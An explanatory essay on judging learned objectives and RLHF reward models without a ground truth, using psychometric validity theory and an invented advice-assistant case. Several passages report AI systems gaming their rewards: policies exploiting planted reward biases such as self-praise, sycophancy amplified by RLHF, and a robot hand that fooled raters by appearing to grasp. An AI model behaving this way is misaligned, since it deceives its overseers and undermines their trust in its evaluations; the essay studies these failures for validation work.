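# Validating value learning without a ground-truth objective

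## Learned objectives and the missing ground truth

Value learning means inferring an objective for an AI system from human behaviour or judgments. Engineers use it when they cannot write the objective down themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts two kinds of task. In chess, the objective fits on one line (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that play against themselves with those numbers have surpassed the best human players. Nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, let alone for giving good advice. A value-learning method therefore uses what people do, or what they say they prefer, to produce a *learned objective*, usually a function that assigns a number to each action or output.

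A square root can be checked by squaring it, but when an objective was learned because nobody could state it, there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Researchers call this missing reference objective, which would be known to be correct, the *ground truth*.

### Learning from demonstrations

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches by trial and error for a *policy*, a way of behaving, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with records of how a person acted and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

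Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can be used to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they choose through a city. The analyst lists features that might matter, such as distance, traffic and hills, and gives each a provisional weight. An algorithm predicts how a driver with those weights would behave, assuming that better routes are more likely but never certain, and adds up the distance, traffic and hills along the predicted routes. If the real drivers climbed fewer hills than predicted, the algorithm increases the penalty for hills and tries again. It stops when the predicted totals match the real ones. Rawat and Rust report that this approach correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a set of Pittsburgh taxi trips excluded from the training data. A later team applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360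 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

Good prediction of routes is a real achievement, but it leaves open whether the weights are the drivers' own, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Suppose the drivers' true reward pays nothing for passing through the old town, and the learned one pays ten points on entering it and takes ten back on leaving. Every route between the same two addresses outside the old town still has the same total as before, so the best route stays best. In general, if r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, then

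r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

explains the observed behaviour equally well. Here s′ is the next situation, E[ ] is an average over what may happen, β is the factor by which later rewards count for less, and h is any function of the situation at all. An even emptier solution always exists. Pay each action the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator chose it, and the resulting reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly while, as Rawat and Rust point out, differing from the true reward.

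A difference between the learned objective and the user's preferences can stay hidden until circumstances change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers outcome A to B, and B to C, but the system has learned the order A, C, B. While A is available, the system chooses it, and an observer would conclude that it had learned correctly. If A becomes unavailable, the system chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

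### Learning from comparisons

For language models, developers usually collect judgments instead of demonstrations. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as far easier than writing a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Developers collect human feedback, fit a *reward model* to it, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a trained model that gives an output or action a score meant to reflect what people want.

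The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks one item over another with a probability equal to that item's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an answer y is e raised to the power of its reward r(y), the probability of preferring answer y1 to answer y2 becomes

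P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With equal rewards, the formula gives 50%. A reward lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%.

To build the reward model, developers commonly take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a question and answer into a single number, r. For each pair of answers the raters compared, the training penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows when the rejected one scores higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

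The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. Since raters compare answers to the same question, adding 100 only to the rewards for answers about mortgages would also fit their choices just as well. A score of 4.2 has no meaning alone, and the comparisons do not show whether a 4.2 for mortgage advice is better than a 3.1 for advice about a knee. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts choices it has not seen, by whether its probabilities match the actual frequencies, and by the behaviour it leads to. The choices are also relative, because both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes, and the rater still picks the less bad one.

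*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about people: their preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers the first answer to the second, and the second to the third, also prefers the first to the third), a single number per answer determines those preferences, and it doesn't matter which rater is judging. The book adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If half the raters want bluntness and half want comfort, the model still has only one number for each answer, so their disagreement looks like random noise.

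### How papers can report accuracy

Research papers on reward learning report how close a learned objective comes to the right one, which is possible because the experimenters chose the right one in advance. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes the usual setup in human-robot interaction research. The experimenters draw a reward function at random, for instance a pair of weights on the length and jerkiness of a robot's path. A simulated user answers questions according to those weights. The learning algorithm sees only the answers, and the experimenters compare its estimate with the original weights.

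For real users, no such weights are available. Gleave and colleagues write that comparison with a ground-truth reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". Even a benchmark's reference may itself be a learned objective, a reward function that its makers trained on a large body of human data. With real people, the remaining option is to hold out some of their choices and measure how often the learned objective predicts them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider such measures suitable for user studies because they need no ground truth, but also indirect and dependent on which choices the test happens to include.

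The indirectness is serious because, as Casper and colleagues observe, the reward model is trained on human approval, which can differ from how desirable an output is. The model therefore learns to reproduce errors that raters share, and when it is tested on new choices by the same raters, reproducing those errors counts as success. Their formal account also has the rater "assumed to have desires consistent with some reward function", which some behavioural economists would reject.

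Some tasks do have a ground truth. A program can check the answer to a maths problem against a known solution, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models are less central for such tasks. Reward models are still necessary when there is no answer to verify.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before reward models existed, since a test of anxiety has no true anxiety score to match. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term *construct* for the unobservable quality that such a test is meant to measure. They argued that when no available standard is fully adequate, support for a test must come from many separate pieces of evidence. Much of the vocabulary for judging measurements without a ground truth comes from this work.

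Their example of how a measurement can surpass its first standard is the thermometer. People once had only touch to judge how hot something was, and touch is unreliable. They came to accept a column of mercury, without ever comparing it with a perfect thermometer, because its height broadly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. A theory of heat later explained why mercury expands.

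For a thermometer, the construct is temperature. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A thermometer dipped twice into the same bath should give the same reading. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A thermometer whose printed scale has slipped by five degrees is still as reliable as before, but every reading is off by five degrees.

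Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, separated two kinds of evidence for validity. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same construct, as when a mercury thermometer and a gas-pressure thermometer rank the same baths in the same order. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure of one construct is not actually measuring another. A thermometer whose reading also changed with air pressure would lack it. Cronbach and Meehl describe *predictive validity*, the success of a score in forecasting a later outcome that matters, such as whether a pond freezes overnight. Campbell and Fiske treat the difference between reliability and convergent validity as one of degree. Two thermometers from the same factory use nearly the same method, so their agreement is evidence of reliability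 but only weak evidence that both are right.

AI researchers have recently taken up these ideas again. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 standard tests to see whether tests with the same stated subject rank the models similarly. One popular test of social bias, scored for accuracy, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. The researchers could identify this failure of discriminant validity without knowing any model's true level of bias.

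Such checks can show that advice is coherent, but coherent advice can still be mistaken. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) illustrates this limit with methods from economics. Six language models advised invented households on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various tax levels. Sensible advice should turn against the policy as the tax rises, and should imply a value for a larger clean-up at least as high as for a smaller one that it includes. The two newest models passed every scorable test of this kind. Yet for a household with an income of $75,000, the amounts their advice implied averaged about four and six times what people in the original survey were willing to pay, though the survey figures are not ground truth either.

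### An invented case: the advice assistant

The following example, including its figures, is invented. A company trains an assistant to answer people's questions about money, work, health and family. It shows raters a question with two answers and asks which would help the user more. It fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to their choices, then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The company says that the reward model scores how much an answer helps the user. Help to the user is the construct, the reward model is the learned objective, and the way the assistant answers is the policy.

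A user asks how to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer advises against it in three sentences, because she would have nothing left for an emergency. The other praises the idea and lists the steps over a page. Most raters prefer the second answer, and the reward model learns to score it one point higher, which amounts to predicting that 73 out of 100 raters would prefer it. That prediction may be accurate, but the raters' choices alone cannot show whether the second answer would help her more.

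The company's staff suspect two *confounds*, properties that correlate with the intended construct in the data but are distinct from it. One is answer length. Longer answers often contain more of what a user needs, but a rater in a hurry may also take length as a sign of care. The other is agreement with the user. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are often good, but a rater may also simply enjoy seeing a plan endorsed. Some real language models also pander to the views of the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in some cases, though how far RLHF causes it remains unclear.

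Suppose the raters chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A script that always picks the longer answer would then predict their choices with 70% accuracy. A reward model that reaches 74% may have learned a good deal about what makes an answer helpful, or it may have learned only to favour long, agreeable answers. In the second case, training would push the assistant towards such answers and its scores would rise, but the company would have no list of truly helpful answers to check them against.

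## How learned objectives are judged today

The company could check its assistant in four ordinary ways, none of which requires a ground truth. Staff could watch how the trained assistant behaves, read the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, probe which parts of an answer change its score, or measure how well the reward model predicts raters' choices that were held out of training. Each check can expose mistakes, but a learned objective can pass all four and still be wrong.

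### Watching the trained policy

Researchers commonly train a policy on the learned objective and look at its *rollouts*, recorded runs of its behaviour. Some failures are obvious in these runs. For example, Casper and colleagues note that language models trained on a reward model often produce nonsense unless developers penalise them for moving too far from their original behaviour.

However, bad rollouts do not show whether the learned reward is wrong or the training failed to find a policy that scores well on it, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell explain in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). If the advice assistant rambles, the company might spend months gathering new ratings when the real problem was a badly tuned training run. The result also depends on the training algorithm, the network design and the amount of computation, and Casper and colleagues found it unclear which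 of these choices matter most. Training a policy for every candidate reward also takes a lot of computation, and repeating this for every situation the system might face is usually infeasible, according to Jenner and Gleave's *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022).

Good rollouts are also ambiguous evidence, because a policy can perform well even when its learned reward is wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a tiny game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal block. The correct reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the block, which hides the block from view, and 0 otherwise. The learned function instead gave 0 if any goal block was visible and 1 if none was. In ordinary play the two rules give the same rewards, and a policy trained on the wrong one performed almost exactly as well as a policy trained on the right one. It did so even in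 a second version of the game with two goal blocks, where the learned rewards were incorrect. But if the grid contained an object that erased all the goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it and earn no true reward.

### Reading the highest and lowest scores

Staff can also sort outputs by score and read the highest and lowest. The highest-scoring outputs are worth reading because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Staff would quickly notice, for example, if an assistant's twenty highest-scoring answers all opened with a compliment.

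Those twenty answers do not show how common the compliments are, or whether they raised the scores. Perhaps the assistant compliments everyone, including the users it gives its worst advice. A reader needs to compare these answers with ordinary outputs and with outputs from earlier in training.

An experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second point. The researchers trained a language model on a reward with a planted bias, such as a bonus for certain words, and had AI agents search the training logs for the step at which the model began to exploit it. In an exploratory run, one agent mostly compared the first outputs with the last. It correctly recognised that the final outputs were exploiting the reward, but it dated the start to step 631, while the researchers' reference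 was step 116. Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to collect three pieces of evidence: early outputs in which the pattern is weak or absent, a stretch in which it rises sharply, and later outputs in which it still earns reward.

### Inspecting the reward model

Inspecting the reward model directly, without training a policy, avoids confusing a bad objective with bad training. A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that most affect the reward model's score. One method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

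Michaud and colleagues used the blurring method on reward functions for Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, the reward depended mostly on the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the reward function could detect points from those pixels alone. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had trained the functions directly on the games' true rewards, without noisy human judgments.

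A saliency map only suggests what a reward function is doing, so the researchers tested the suggestion by altering the inputs. When they deleted the goal block in the grid game, the reward rose to nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. They then added a second goal block and placed the agent on one of the two, and the reward fell to nearly 0.

Even a confirmed oddity may be harmless. When the researchers hid Seaquest's score display, the learned reward became much noisier, yet a policy trained on it still performed somewhat comparably. Part of the difficulty is that very different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, as in the earlier example of the drivers and the old town. Jenner and Gleave therefore search among the equivalent versions of a reward for the simplest one and display that. Their method recovered a simple reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere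 from versions they had deliberately scrambled. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy after the same treatment, probably because they contained real errors. Both studies used small games and simple control tasks. A page of advice is much harder to inspect, because its flaw may be a missing warning, which no map can highlight.

### Predicting choices kept out of training

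Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen human choices that a reward model predicts correctly, is easy to measure. It can reveal that a reward model has learned nothing useful or has only memorised its training data. But the score means little without knowing the highest accuracy achievable, which depends partly on how often people agree. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, agreement between people approached 80% on 300 samples.

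Suppose that two raters choose the same answer in 75% of pairs. If every pair divides opinion equally, with a share p of raters choosing the more popular answer, two raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.85.

A model that always picked the more popular answer would then match a given rater 85% of the time, and no model could do better without knowing who was rating. If instead raters are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half, they still agree 75% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is only 75%. The advice company's reward model, at 74%, could therefore be one point or eleven points below the best possible accuracy. The labels also depend on which annotators are included. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on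 harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Human approval as both lesson and test

A perfect score would not show that a reward model has learned the right objective. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that when people judge the outputs of a policy that was itself trained on human approval, "training and evaluation failures will be correlated". The same holds for held-out comparisons. Suppose the raters always agree, but in 20 of every 100 pairs they choose the answer that helps the user less. A reward model that copies the raters perfectly will score 100%, while one that always identifies the more helpful answer will score 80% and rank lower. Adding test pairs would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

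Such shared errors are well known. Besides a bias toward longer answers, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A second group of raters would probably miss many of the same ones. Casper and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand trained on the approval of people who saw it only in flat images. It learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Anyone judging its rollouts from the same angle would have approved too.

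Recruitment can also increase agreement among raters. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened prospective annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. This was reasonable because the researchers openly aimed to align the model with their own preferences. But when a developer screens raters this way, high agreement among them is weak evidence that their judgments are right, because people who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired.

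### A reference check on 24 steps

Many developers now use a second language model as the judge, so that judge must itself be validated. In the study by Wang and colleagues, for example, a language model served as the "clean" judge and scored each output from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 whenever it detected a planted feature, such as self-praise, and the policy trained on the sum. Reward hacking appeared as a rising total while the clean score stagnated or fell. The conclusion that quality suffered therefore holds only if the clean score measures quality fairly.

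Wang and colleagues checked the clean score against human scoring on 24 evaluation steps drawn at random from different training runs. Two of them divided the work equally and scored the model's responses with the same rubrics and guidelines as the judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, and they conclude that the clean score "accurately mirrors human judgment".

A lot depends on this small check. Its description includes no measure of agreement between the two authors, so we can't know whether a third person would have agreed with them or with the judge. It also doesn't report how widely the scores varied. If the human scores had been spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, a useless judge that gave everything 0.65 would have had a mean error of only 0.075. An average of absolute errors also hides whether the judge scored too high or too low. If the 24 steps were spread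 evenly over the eight runs with a planted bias, there were only three per run, too few to detect whether the judge's scoring gradually became more lenient or strict as the outputs changed.

The damage is limited. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation partly by the gap between the total and the clean score, using thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12. An error of 0.095 is as large as some of those thresholds, but it doesn't affect the gap, because the clean score is part of both quantities and cancels out. Results on a health benchmark also support the claim that quality falls. A model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

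A check can involve several people and still be easy to pass. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed an AI judge's scores on 254 criteria and marked 97.5% of the individual verdicts "reasonable". The criteria came from only ten cases, and the annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning before answering. Accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently.

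### What papers report

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that studies in neighbouring research are usually thinly documented, although the surveys do not count studies of reward models separately. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Only 46% of the papers reported how far the annotators agreed, or 51% of those with more than one annotator. About half included the guidelines given to annotators, 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none had calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. The typical paper reported 7 of 20 basic details, even though the survey counted brief mentions.

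*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, reached a similar result. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers matched carefully settled human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The papers described recruitment in 90.4% of tasks but annotator training in only 18.7%, and they released usable guidelines in 34.1%. Documentation was poorer when people were evaluating models than when they were building datasets, even though such evaluations often support a paper's main claim. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a missing detail does not prove that the researchers skipped the step.

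Evidence of validity is also patchy. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests and 27% relied at least partly on examples chosen for convenience. Social scientists also use language models to label texts, and *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found eight labelling tasks, in six papers, with no reported validation. Researchers who did validate their labels relied mostly on convergent validity. Commercial reward models are even harder to assess because, as Lambert observes, outsiders cannot measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received.

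### The case for qualitative evaluation

Researchers need to examine examples as well as count patterns, because a count covers only what somebody has already thought of. Michaud and colleagues found by looking at pictures that the objective learned for Seaquest depended on the score display, which made a simple experiment possible. Nobody would have started with a statistic for that dependence. Reading also catches patterns that have no fixed wording. In the experiment with planted biases, counts of particular words helped an AI agent find overused phrases, but they were less useful for self-praise, which can take many forms. For self-praise, the agent relied more on reading high-scoring outputs and refining a description of what they had in common.

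Qualitative work can also explain why raters disagree. Low agreement might come from careless raters, vague instructions or a real difference in values, and each calls for a different remedy. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) could tell these causes apart only because they interviewed the psychiatrists who did the rating. The interviews showed that the low agreement reflected different clinical outlooks.

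The objections to judging a system by reading its outputs concern how people usually do the reading. A researcher who picks the examples can illustrate almost any conclusion, and one who knows which output came from the favoured system may read it more kindly. Criteria invented during the reading tend to fit whatever the reader has just seen. Small samples also miss rare failures. If 2% of an assistant's answers contain a dangerous omission, someone who reads 20 random answers has about one chance in three of seeing at least one. With 150 answers, the chance is 95%. These figures hold only if the sample is random and readers recognise the omission when they see it, so reading more answers doesn't help when all the readers make the same error.

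### Making the reading systematic

Most of these faults have known remedies. One is to set a sampling rule before anyone reads the samples. The rule need not be random, but it determines what readers can conclude. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, selected the 15 matched pairs in which the reviewers most strongly favoured an AI-written paper over a human one. This selection is useful for examining the worst cases but provides no estimate of the typical case.

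The same study hid each paper's authorship from its human readers. It removed figures and references that might have revealed the author, which risked making some papers look incomplete. Two people judged every pair, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a separate part of Wang and colleagues' study, five authors independently rated the planted feature in 120 outputs as absent, emerging or dominant. They practised on other examples first, then saw the outputs in shuffled order, without the rewards or the training step. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 outputs, and at least three agreed on every one. This check is much stronger than the one on 24 steps, but the raters had a simpler task, because it is easier to tell whether an answer praises itself than whether it is good.

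Researchers who use separate samples can fix their criteria in advance and still notice the unexpected, which is the main strength of qualitative work. Mei and colleagues drafted their list of questions while reading small batches of papers, revised it over four rounds, trained the other readers for three weeks, and then applied it to the full collection. Even so, the trained readers matched the lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, on yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported. Judgments about whether advice helps someone are unlikely to be more consistent than that.

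For the advice assistant, staff could read a first batch of answers and write down every kind of failure they find. They would then turn the list into definitions, draw 150 new answers at random, and give each answer to two readers who see neither its reward score nor the other's verdict. A separate batch of top-scoring answers would show whether the reward model favours any of the failures. Writing the definitions is the hard part, because staff must decide what they mean by help before they can define a failure to help.

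## Stating what the objective is supposed to capture

The advice company must decide what it means by "help" before anyone can say which results would show that its reward model measures it. Validation therefore starts with a written claim that names the people whose wants the learned objective should capture, the situations it covers, and how the developer will use the scores.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, writes that the literature on psychological testing gave detailed advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind to collect, which encouraged researchers to choose whatever was convenient. He compares this to an old joke about a pilot who has lost the radio and the compass but reports that a strong tail wind has the plane making excellent time. Similarly, a developer who keeps improving held-out accuracy without having said what the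 score should mean cannot tell whether the learned objective is getting closer to what it is supposed to capture.

### What a score means and what it is for

Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a test score, not of the test itself. The advice company could interpret its reward model's scores as predictions of which answer raters will choose, as measurements of how much an answer helps the user, or as a good target for training. Each interpretation needs different evidence. An accuracy of 74% on held-out choices directly supports the first. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure help, and weaker still that they are a good training target, because training will produce answers unlike those the raters compared.

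Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are different concerns, and that using "validity" for both has hindered progress. The distinction applies to reward models because a score can rank today's answers correctly and still be a poor training target. Training searches for high-scoring answers and will find any that score well by mistake. The company should therefore state the score's meaning and its use separately and collect evidence for each.

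Kane's method is to write down the reasoning from a score to a conclusion or decision, which Kane calls the *interpretive argument*, and then test its assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides this reasoning into four steps. For the advice company, *scoring* turns raters' choices into numbers. *Generalisation* assumes that other raters and similar questions would have produced similar numbers. *Extrapolation* assumes that the answers raters prefer will help users in their lives, and *implications* covers the decision to train the assistant on the score. Kane advises researchers to concentrate on the assumptions that look most doubtful at the outset. Here the doubtful step is extrapolation, and collecting more comparisons would not strengthen it, although it would strengthen generalisation.

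What counts as a confound also depends on the written claim. Messick gives the example of a maths test that rewards clear explanation. Communication skill might be irrelevant if the test is supposed to measure mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American teaching standards call mathematical power. Similarly, a warm tone is a confound if help means accurate information, but part of the construct if help includes comfort. The company has to choose the definition itself, because no statistic can determine which one is right.

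### Whose wants, and of what kind

"Help to the user" doesn't specify who judges what is helpful. The woman who wants to invest in her friend's restaurant, the rater who reads her question, the company, and a husband who shares her savings might all rank the two answers differently. The reward model learns from raters, so a claim that it captures what users find helpful needs an argument that raters judge as users would.

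It also leaves open which of the user's judgments should count. At least four targets are possible, and they call for different evidence.

| Target | For the woman with the restaurant plan | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | The answer she would pick tonight | One choice between two answers |
| Stable preference | The answer she would pick again next week, with the question reworded | Repeated choices at different times and in different wordings |
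| Considered judgment | The answer she would pick after learning the risks and thinking them over | Choices made after information and reflection |
| Shared norm | The answer people think a responsible adviser owes her | Agreement among a wide range of people about what advisers should do |

Ordinary preference data consist of momentary choices, usually made by someone other than the user. Developers often describe the result as though it were one of the other three. This difference matters even when everyone chooses sincerely. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it barely affects health. An assistant that serves what the person actually wants would help them smoke, while one that serves what they would want with accurate beliefs would not.

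Using considered judgment as the target for an advice assistant gives the developer a good deal of power. Somebody must choose which facts the woman hears and how long she reflects, and those choices can change her answer. Using stable preferences avoids this problem if people have them, which the company will have to test. Shared norms are needed when advice affects people who never asked for it, and these norms can take priority over what the user wants.

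How closely the objective must match what anyone actually wants depends on how it will be used. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a developer who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can use any inferred reward that improves the imitation. The same reward could be useless to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

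### Borsboom's rival definition

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Validity in this sense does not depend on evidence. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, and it was valid before anyone had a theory of heat. If helpful answers were usually long and a reward model responded only to length, its scores would correlate with helpfulness. But helpfulness would not cause the scores, so the model would not be a valid measure of it, however high the correlation.

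In *Validity and Truth*, the same three psychologists argue the point more sharply, writing that if measurement were only correlation, "everything measures everything else to a certain extent". They distinguish validity from validation, just as truth is distinct from verification. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), Messick instead treats validity as a matter of degree that can change with new findings.

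*Validity and Truth* also argues that whether IQ scores measure intelligence depends on what "measure" means. On a strict theory, in which numbers must mirror observed relations between people, IQ scores measure nothing, since two people with different patterns of answers can receive the same score. On one loose theory, every test measures its own average score perfectly, so every test is valid by definition. Borsboom and colleagues found no logical or empirical reason that forces a choice between such theories. They concluded, to their own surprise, that Messick was right that validity involves norms and values.

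The advice company could easily adopt the loose theory by defining help as whatever raters approve of. Its claim would then be nearly impossible to refute and would no longer be about users. The company would do better to use Kane's method and include Borsboom's causal condition among the assumptions it tests. Under that condition, an answer's score should rise if the answer becomes more helpful while its length and tone stay the same.

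### What choices cannot settle

Some parts of the claim are beyond the reach of preference data, however much the company collects. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer one answer to another. The Bradley-Terry formula gave this figure for a reward gap of 1, but it assumed a particular amount of noise in people's choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a more general version with a number for how strongly choices respond to reward. With k for that sensitivity, the formula is

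P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(k · (r(y1) − r(y2))).

A gap of 1 with k = 1 gives 73%. A gap of 0.5 with k = 2 also gives 73%, but describes people whose choices are twice as sensitive to reward. A gap of −1 with k = −1 gives 73% too, and describes people who systematically choose the worse answer. More comparisons would measure the product of k and the gap more precisely, but could not separate the two.

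Confusing a gap of 1 with a gap of 0.5 is often harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It matters when developers weigh the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour, or when they pool raters, since a consistent rater will look like one with stronger preferences. Confusing 1 with −1 is always harmful because it reverses which answer is preferred. Standard methods avoid this by assuming that k is positive, which is reasonable when one answer is clear and the other is garbled. But raters might still choose the worse answer most of the time on a few topics, such as risky investments, while choosing well elsewhere.

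If every score on one topic includes the same added constant, comparing answers to the same question won't reveal it, but it will distort the company's averages across topics. Suppose every answer about mortgages carries a meaningless bonus of 2 points. If mortgages grow from 20% to 50% of questions, the assistant's average score rises by 0.6 although no answer has changed. The company therefore can't use the average to show that the assistant is improving, or to decide which topics need work, unless it collects data that link one question to another.

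Where a task has several steps, rewards can also move between steps without leaving a trace in behaviour, as with the drivers' points for entering and leaving the old town. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. In the formula given with that example, h works like a credit attached to each situation. Over a journey of n steps the intermediate credits cancel, and the total changes by only

βⁿ · h(final situation) − h(starting situation).

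The credit is zero wherever a task ends, and if the task never ends, the discount factor β shrinks the first term to zero. Every course of action from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays best. Reading such a reward step by step could still badly mislead someone. If an assistant's learned reward added five points as soon as a user felt reassured and subtracted them at the end of the conversation, a reader might conclude that the reward favored reassurance.

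Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited supply. If people compare whole courses of action, and their choices follow the formula with a known k, the data determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards for situations that never arise. If people can also compare fragments, the ambiguity from potential shaping is removed too. Noisy choices are more informative than perfectly consistent ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. For example, if a person always ranks a thriving restaurant above untouched savings, and untouched savings above bankruptcy, the rankings don't show whether the restaurant is worth the risk.

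Most of the data sources they studied contain enough information to find the best policy, as long as the system stays in the environment where it learned. That guarantee can fail in a new environment. Suppose a recommendation succeeds half the time during training. One reward function gives 0 whatever happens, and another gives 10 for success and −10 for failure. Both average 0, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the recommendation succeeds 90% of the time in the new environment, the first still averages 0 but the second averages 8. This result depends on letting rewards vary with what happens next, but it is a good reason to state in the claim which situations it is meant to cover.

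All of these theorems assume that the learning method has the right model of how people choose. Skalse doubts that anyone will ever completely remove the ambiguity or the mistaken assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### When people make mistakes

The possibility that people systematically choose the worse option raises a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that an observer who sees only the actions cannot infer both parts without further assumptions, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour.

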